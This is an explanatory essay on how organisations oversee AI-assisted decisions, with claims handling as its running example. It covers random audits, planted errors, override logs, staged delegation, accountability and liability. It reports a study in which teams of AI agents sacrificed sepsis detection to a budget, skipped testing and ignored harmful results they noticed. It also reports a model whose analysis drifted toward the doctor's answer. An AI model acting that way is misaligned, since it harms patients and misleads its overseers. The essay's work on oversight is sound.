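Whether people decide before or after seeing the AI's opinion matters less when the AI is better than they are. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a language model's opinion either before or after giving their own on difficult cases. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a gap that could be chance. With ordinary reference sources, doctors scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so doctors gained by moving towards its answers, and people who have already committed to an answer may move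 less. The trial reports average scores, whereas deciding first is meant to help in the cases the AI gets wrong.

Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the model's analysis drifted towards the doctor's answer, even though the model was instructed to analyse each case before considering that answer. An insurer that wants two separate opinions should therefore also withhold the clerk's notes from the machine.

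If the clerk decided every file before seeing the recommendation, the machine would save none of the clerk's time. Deciding first makes more sense for the 26 flagged claims. For some of those, the clerk may not need the recommendation, since under the best division of the chest X-rays discussed earlier, the radiologists who took a case mostly didn't see the AI's estimates.

### Random samples that show who is better

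To choose between the machine and its staff, an organisation needs to know which makes fewer mistakes, but its records often don't show this. Court records, for example, don't show what detained defendants would have done if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed how to get around this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which staff see the machine's advice.

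Take a group of bail hearings. Let $r_b$ be the share of defendants whom the judge released and who then offended, $r_g$ the share whom the judge released and who behaved well, and $g$ the unknown share who would have behaved well if released. The judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who offends or by holding back someone who would not have, so the error rate is

$$r_b + (g - r_g)$$

Random assignment makes $g$ the same, on average, in hearings with and without advice, so it cancels when the court subtracts one error rate from the other. Suppose that in every 100 hearings without advice, the judge releases 16 people who offend and 64 who don't, and that with advice the numbers are 13 and 62. The difference is $(13-62)-(16-64) = -1$, so the advice prevents one mistake per 100 hearings. The court can calculate this without knowing what any detained person would have done.

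Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to almost 1,900 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a points system recommended either release on a signature or cash bail. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 25% when the judge had, but the judge's error rate did not change. The points system alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from people who would not have offended. A language model would also have done worse than the judge.

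The Wisconsin result is close to the opposite of what Angelova and colleagues found in another American city, where 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Part of the difference may come from how the studies compared judges with algorithms. Angelova and colleagues matched each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, while the Wisconsin study used the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. An organisation that relied on either study to decide how much freedom to give its staff could easily give them too much or too little.

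At the claims desk, the insurer could hide the recommendation on a random tenth of the files that the clerk reads. It also needs an experienced clerk to take a random sample of finished claims, mostly ones that nobody flagged, and decide them again from scratch. These repeat decisions are the equivalent of the second reading that exposed the 11 cancers in Córdoba, and they supply the results that the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model never saw.

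The cost is modest. If 3.5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Even if each re-examination costs $90, three times the normal check, the total is $36,000, or 48 cents per claim across 75,000 claims a year.

Audits also change incentives. If auditors find wrong payments and wrong refusals equally often and the insurer treats them alike, the clerk needs to be only 50% sure that a refusal is wrong before overturning it, rather than the earlier 83%.

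Some audits should include a call to the claimant, because an auditor who reads only the file will miss what it lacks, such as a phone call about the burst pipe. An audit also achieves nothing if its results go to someone who would rather not act on them.

### Planted errors

Besides checking a random sample of decisions, an organisation can test its reviewers by planting known mistakes in their work and recording whether they catch them. This addresses the loss of alertness that comes with reviewing a machine that is nearly always right.

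Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. A compulsory delay before answering did not eliminate this effect, and neither did live feedback showing people which parts of the picture they had not looked at. A rule that reviewers must spend two minutes on each file may therefore help less than expected.

Planted targets worked better. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the 250 real pictures contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra pictures that each contained a T, and showed the students where it was, the students found more of the real Ts with hardly any more false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came less from the feedback than from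 making targets seem more common.

However, when students had to look for both a T and an O, planting one letter more often mainly helped them find that letter. Similarly, planted typing errors would help a claims reviewer catch typing errors but do little to help them notice a policy clause that doesn't apply. In the emissions-report experiment described earlier, people already caught most typing errors and missed most broken rules, so the insurer should plant mistakes like the kitchen refusal.

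Airports have used planted errors to test baggage screeners for years. Software adds stored images of guns and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, and EU rules require screeners who miss too many to retrain and pass a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from one airport, where staff normally caught 88% of them. About a third looked wrong in some way, such as a gun that passed through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners who learn to spot bad fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

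Tests of reviewers should include sound recommendations as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students judged four sound and four flawed AI suggestions about their own writing. Asking reviewers how confident they feel can't replace such a test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran only generic checks.

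Regulators could also ask for proof that human reviewers catch and correct errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts a checklist, which can confirm that a reviewer exists, with a trial of whether reviewers detect bad outputs and correct them accurately. A checklist would have passed a doctor who signed refusals in 1.2 seconds each. Trials, however, need expertise in running experiments, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them.

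### Recording overrides and judging the reasons

Managers who see only that an employee overrode the machine may punish good overrides along with bad ones. A log of overrides addresses this if it records the reason and somebody later judges whether the reason was good.

Researchers have studied such records for drug-safety alerts. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of these alerts, according to *Learning from Disagreement* (2026). Heavy workloads and repeated exposure make clinicians tire of alerts, so some may dismiss sound warnings unread. Researchers have therefore catalogued the reasons clinicians give for overriding them and reviewed whether the overrides were appropriate.

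When the clerk at the claims desk disagrees with the machine, the clerk is usually right about unusual claims and usually wrong about ordinary ones. A log that records the reason for each override would let the insurer encourage those based on specific information, such as a burst pipe reported in the covering note, and discourage those made because the refusal seemed harsh.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard format for such a log and illustrates it with insurance claims. The reviewer tags each change with a reason and records whether they replaced the agent's decision or only improved its explanation. Many corrected explanations around one policy clause suggest a poor template, while many replaced decisions suggest an unclear policy or too little information. The tags could also show what kind of fact the machine misses. If reviewers keep writing "customer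 told me by phone", the insurer needs to add a question to its form. If they keep writing "stated in the note", the machine is missing information it already has, and the insurer needs a better model.

Overseers can use logs to identify people who follow the machine only when it suits them. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 managers rated an imaginary employee and could use an algorithm's score. About 60% used a high score, but only 42% used a low one, apparently because they feared damaging the relationship. Letting managers change the weights behind the score raised use of the low score to 63%, while letting them adjust the final score did not help. The experiment did not test whether the resulting ratings were more accurate.

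*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring staff to give reasons when they agree with the machine as well as when they override it, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Writing reasons for 300 files a day at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, so the requirement is better suited to the flagged claims. Staff may still paste in the same phrase every time, but that is harder to do if a reviewer asks what the clerk made of the covering note, as in the process accountability described earlier.

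Designers could also use a log to see how far people follow the advice, and adjust the advice accordingly. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* gives a mathematical method for choosing the advice that leads to the best result when people follow it only partly. The hotel software did something similar when it exaggerated its price changes, which gave managers a reason to trust it less.

Nobody has yet compared otherwise similar organisations with and without such logs, so the case for them rests on what they would let managers see.

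### Widening authority in stages

An organisation can let a machine make a few harmless decisions at first and extend its authority as evidence builds up. This protects against managers handing over a whole class of work because of a good average score. Two proposals from 2026 set the limits differently.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that oversight of an AI agent should depend on the task. They recommend stricter control for actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting a database or emailing an outsider, than for drafting an email, and more oversight for tasks whose results are hard to check. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* for the instructions a subordinate carries out without question. A language-model agent's zone may include anything its safety training does not forbid, so a misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents unchallenged.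 They want agents to stop and ask a person when a request is permitted but ambiguous in its context.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, starts from the machine's record. The organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from a process that it has already validated:

$$u^{\text{Exec}} = \alpha\,u^{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\,u^{\text{Ref}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the AI has no influence, to 1, where the decision is fully delegated to it. The policy adjusts $\alpha$ according to evidence about the AI's reliability and the risk involved. High stated confidence from the AI is not enough to raise it. Dixon tested the policy in simulations and on historical market data. In the simulations, it beat five simpler policies when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a cautious rule that pulled decisions back towards the validated process did better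 when the AI was persistently poor.

The weighted average suits investments, where holding half as many shares is a sensible compromise, but an insurer can't compromise that way on whether to refuse a claim. Even for repair estimates, averaging gives the wrong answer when one side knows something decisive, as the clerk did about the underfloor heating. For an insurer, $\alpha$ makes more sense as the proportion of claims, or the maximum size of claim, that the machine may settle alone.

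The insurer could begin by letting the machine pay claims under $500 but not refuse any. Before extending its authority, the insurer would audit a random sample. If $n$ audited decisions contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong therefore takes about 300 clean audits. Those 300 count only for claims of the same kind, because a spotless record on stolen bicycles reveals little about floods. A new version of the model needs fresh evidence too.

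An insurer can easily overstate how reversible its refusals are. Policyholders can appeal, but if most give up, most wrong refusals are permanent. The insurer should therefore judge reversibility by how often wrong refusals are corrected.

Neither proposal has been tested in a field trial, but many organisations already limit how much agents do without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

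### Putting one person in charge

If the clerk, the manager and the software team each assume that someone else is checking the system, nobody may check it. Naming one person with both the duty and the power to fix the system addresses this problem. The best recent evidence comes from teams of AI agents.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both.

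Teams sacrificed more patients to the budget than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases, although two less capable models showed gaps of only one to five points. Averaged over five models, these arrangements caught more cases than the ordinary team:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points |
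| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points |
| Team with both the document and the lead | 32 points |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers and had authority to change any part of the program. Telling all eight that each was personally responsible did not reliably help, nor did having agents review one another's work or requiring them to report concerns to the project manager.

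Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed fewer harmful results, and more often did nothing about the ones they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the single agent and the team. The safety document seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious.

On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and the three behaviours explained less of them. Using the lead and the document together was again the most reliable arrangement. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

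The result only partly transfers to human organisations. A program that treated every patient would have scored perfectly on safety, so catching more cases does not by itself mean better decisions overall. Unlike a human safety lead, the agents also had no careers to protect, no bonus to lose and no colleagues who might resent them. The agent in charge could repair the program directly, whereas a compliance officer may only be able to write a memo about the problem.

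An insurer that names the clerk as responsible without giving the clerk time or power creates the moral crumple zone described earlier. The person in charge should be able to take a whole class of claims away from the machine and receive the audit results directly, and should not earn a bonus from the savings.

### Notice, reasons, appeals and liability

The arrangements described so far depend on the organisation wanting to find its mistakes. An organisation that profits from wrong refusals may need outside pressure beyond the legal duties of review, because a reviewer can sometimes satisfy those duties with a quick signature.

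The claimant often knows the fact that the machine lacks. If the insurer explains that it refused the claim because the pipe leaked slowly, the claimant can reply that it burst overnight. A letter that only announces the refusal gives the claimant nothing to correct. The insurer could send the explanation before the refusal takes effect and disclose that a machine made the assessment. It must not treat silence as agreement, which Michigan's unemployment agency allegedly did.

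Appeals correct individual mistakes, but few people file them, even in Medicare Advantage, where more than 80% of appeals succeed. The reversal rate covers only contested refusals, so a regulator should publish it with the appeal rate and the error rate in a random sample of uncontested refusals. A successful appeal should also prompt a search for other people affected by the same fault, which did not happen when Australian tribunals rejected income averaging.

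Liability gives the organisation a financial reason to care. Suppose that an average error costs the insurer $200 and the claimant $800, and that claimants prove a share $a$ of the errors. The insurer bears the full expected cost only if it pays each successful claimant

$$K = \frac{800}{a}$$

If claimants prove one error in ten, each award must be $8,000 for the insurer to bear, on average, the $800 a claimant loses per error. If clear reasons and easy appeals raise the share to four in ten, the award can be $2,000. If successful claimants recover only their own $800 and one in ten succeeds, the insurer's expected cost per error rises from $200 to $280. The insurer would then delegate the whole desk as long as fewer than 33% of claims were unusual. That threshold is better than the 43% without liability, but still far above the 16% that is best for everyone.

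Who pays damages matters as much as the amount. If the doctor or clerk who signed is liable, they have a reason to make whichever choice looks safest in court, as the studies of mock jurors suggested. Making the organisation liable puts the damages on the party that can change the targets, the staffing and the machine. Damages set too high would push an insurer to delegate too little or to pay invalid claims.

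Existing law may not make clear who should pay for the harm. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a "responsibility gap", because liability rules depend on identifying a person with intent and control. Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing about legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that the emerging rules assume a single agent. But one agent may pass parts of a job to agents built by other companies. A simple solution would be to make the organisation that used the system pay the injured person and then recover the money from its suppliers. That person would not have to work out which agent made the mistake.

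### Ranking the arrangements by evidence

The order below reflects how well researchers have tested each arrangement. One near the bottom could still do more good than one near the top.

| Rank | Arrangement | Best evidence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selective routing | Two large trials in breast screening | The signal misses cases that depend on a missing fact |
| 2 | Random samples and randomly withheld advice | A randomised trial in a court; it shows who is better but doesn't correct anything by itself | Nobody acts on the results |
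| 3 | Planted errors | Laboratory experiments and long use at airports | The planted errors don't resemble the real ones |
| 4 | Deciding before seeing the advice | Several experiments with mixed results | It costs time, and people may cling to a worse first answer |
| 5 | One person in charge | Experiments with AI agents only | The person has the blame without the power |
| 6 | Notice, reasons and appeals | Records of reversed decisions; no test of whether organisations delegate better afterwards | Few people appeal |
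| 7 | Override logs with judged reasons | Studies showing that good and bad overrides have different reasons; no test of the logs | Staff enter stock phrases |
| 8 | Authority widened in stages | Theory alone, apart from simulations and replayed market data | Success on easy cases justifies authority over hard ones |
| 9 | Liability for the organisation | Theory alone | Injured people rarely prove the error |
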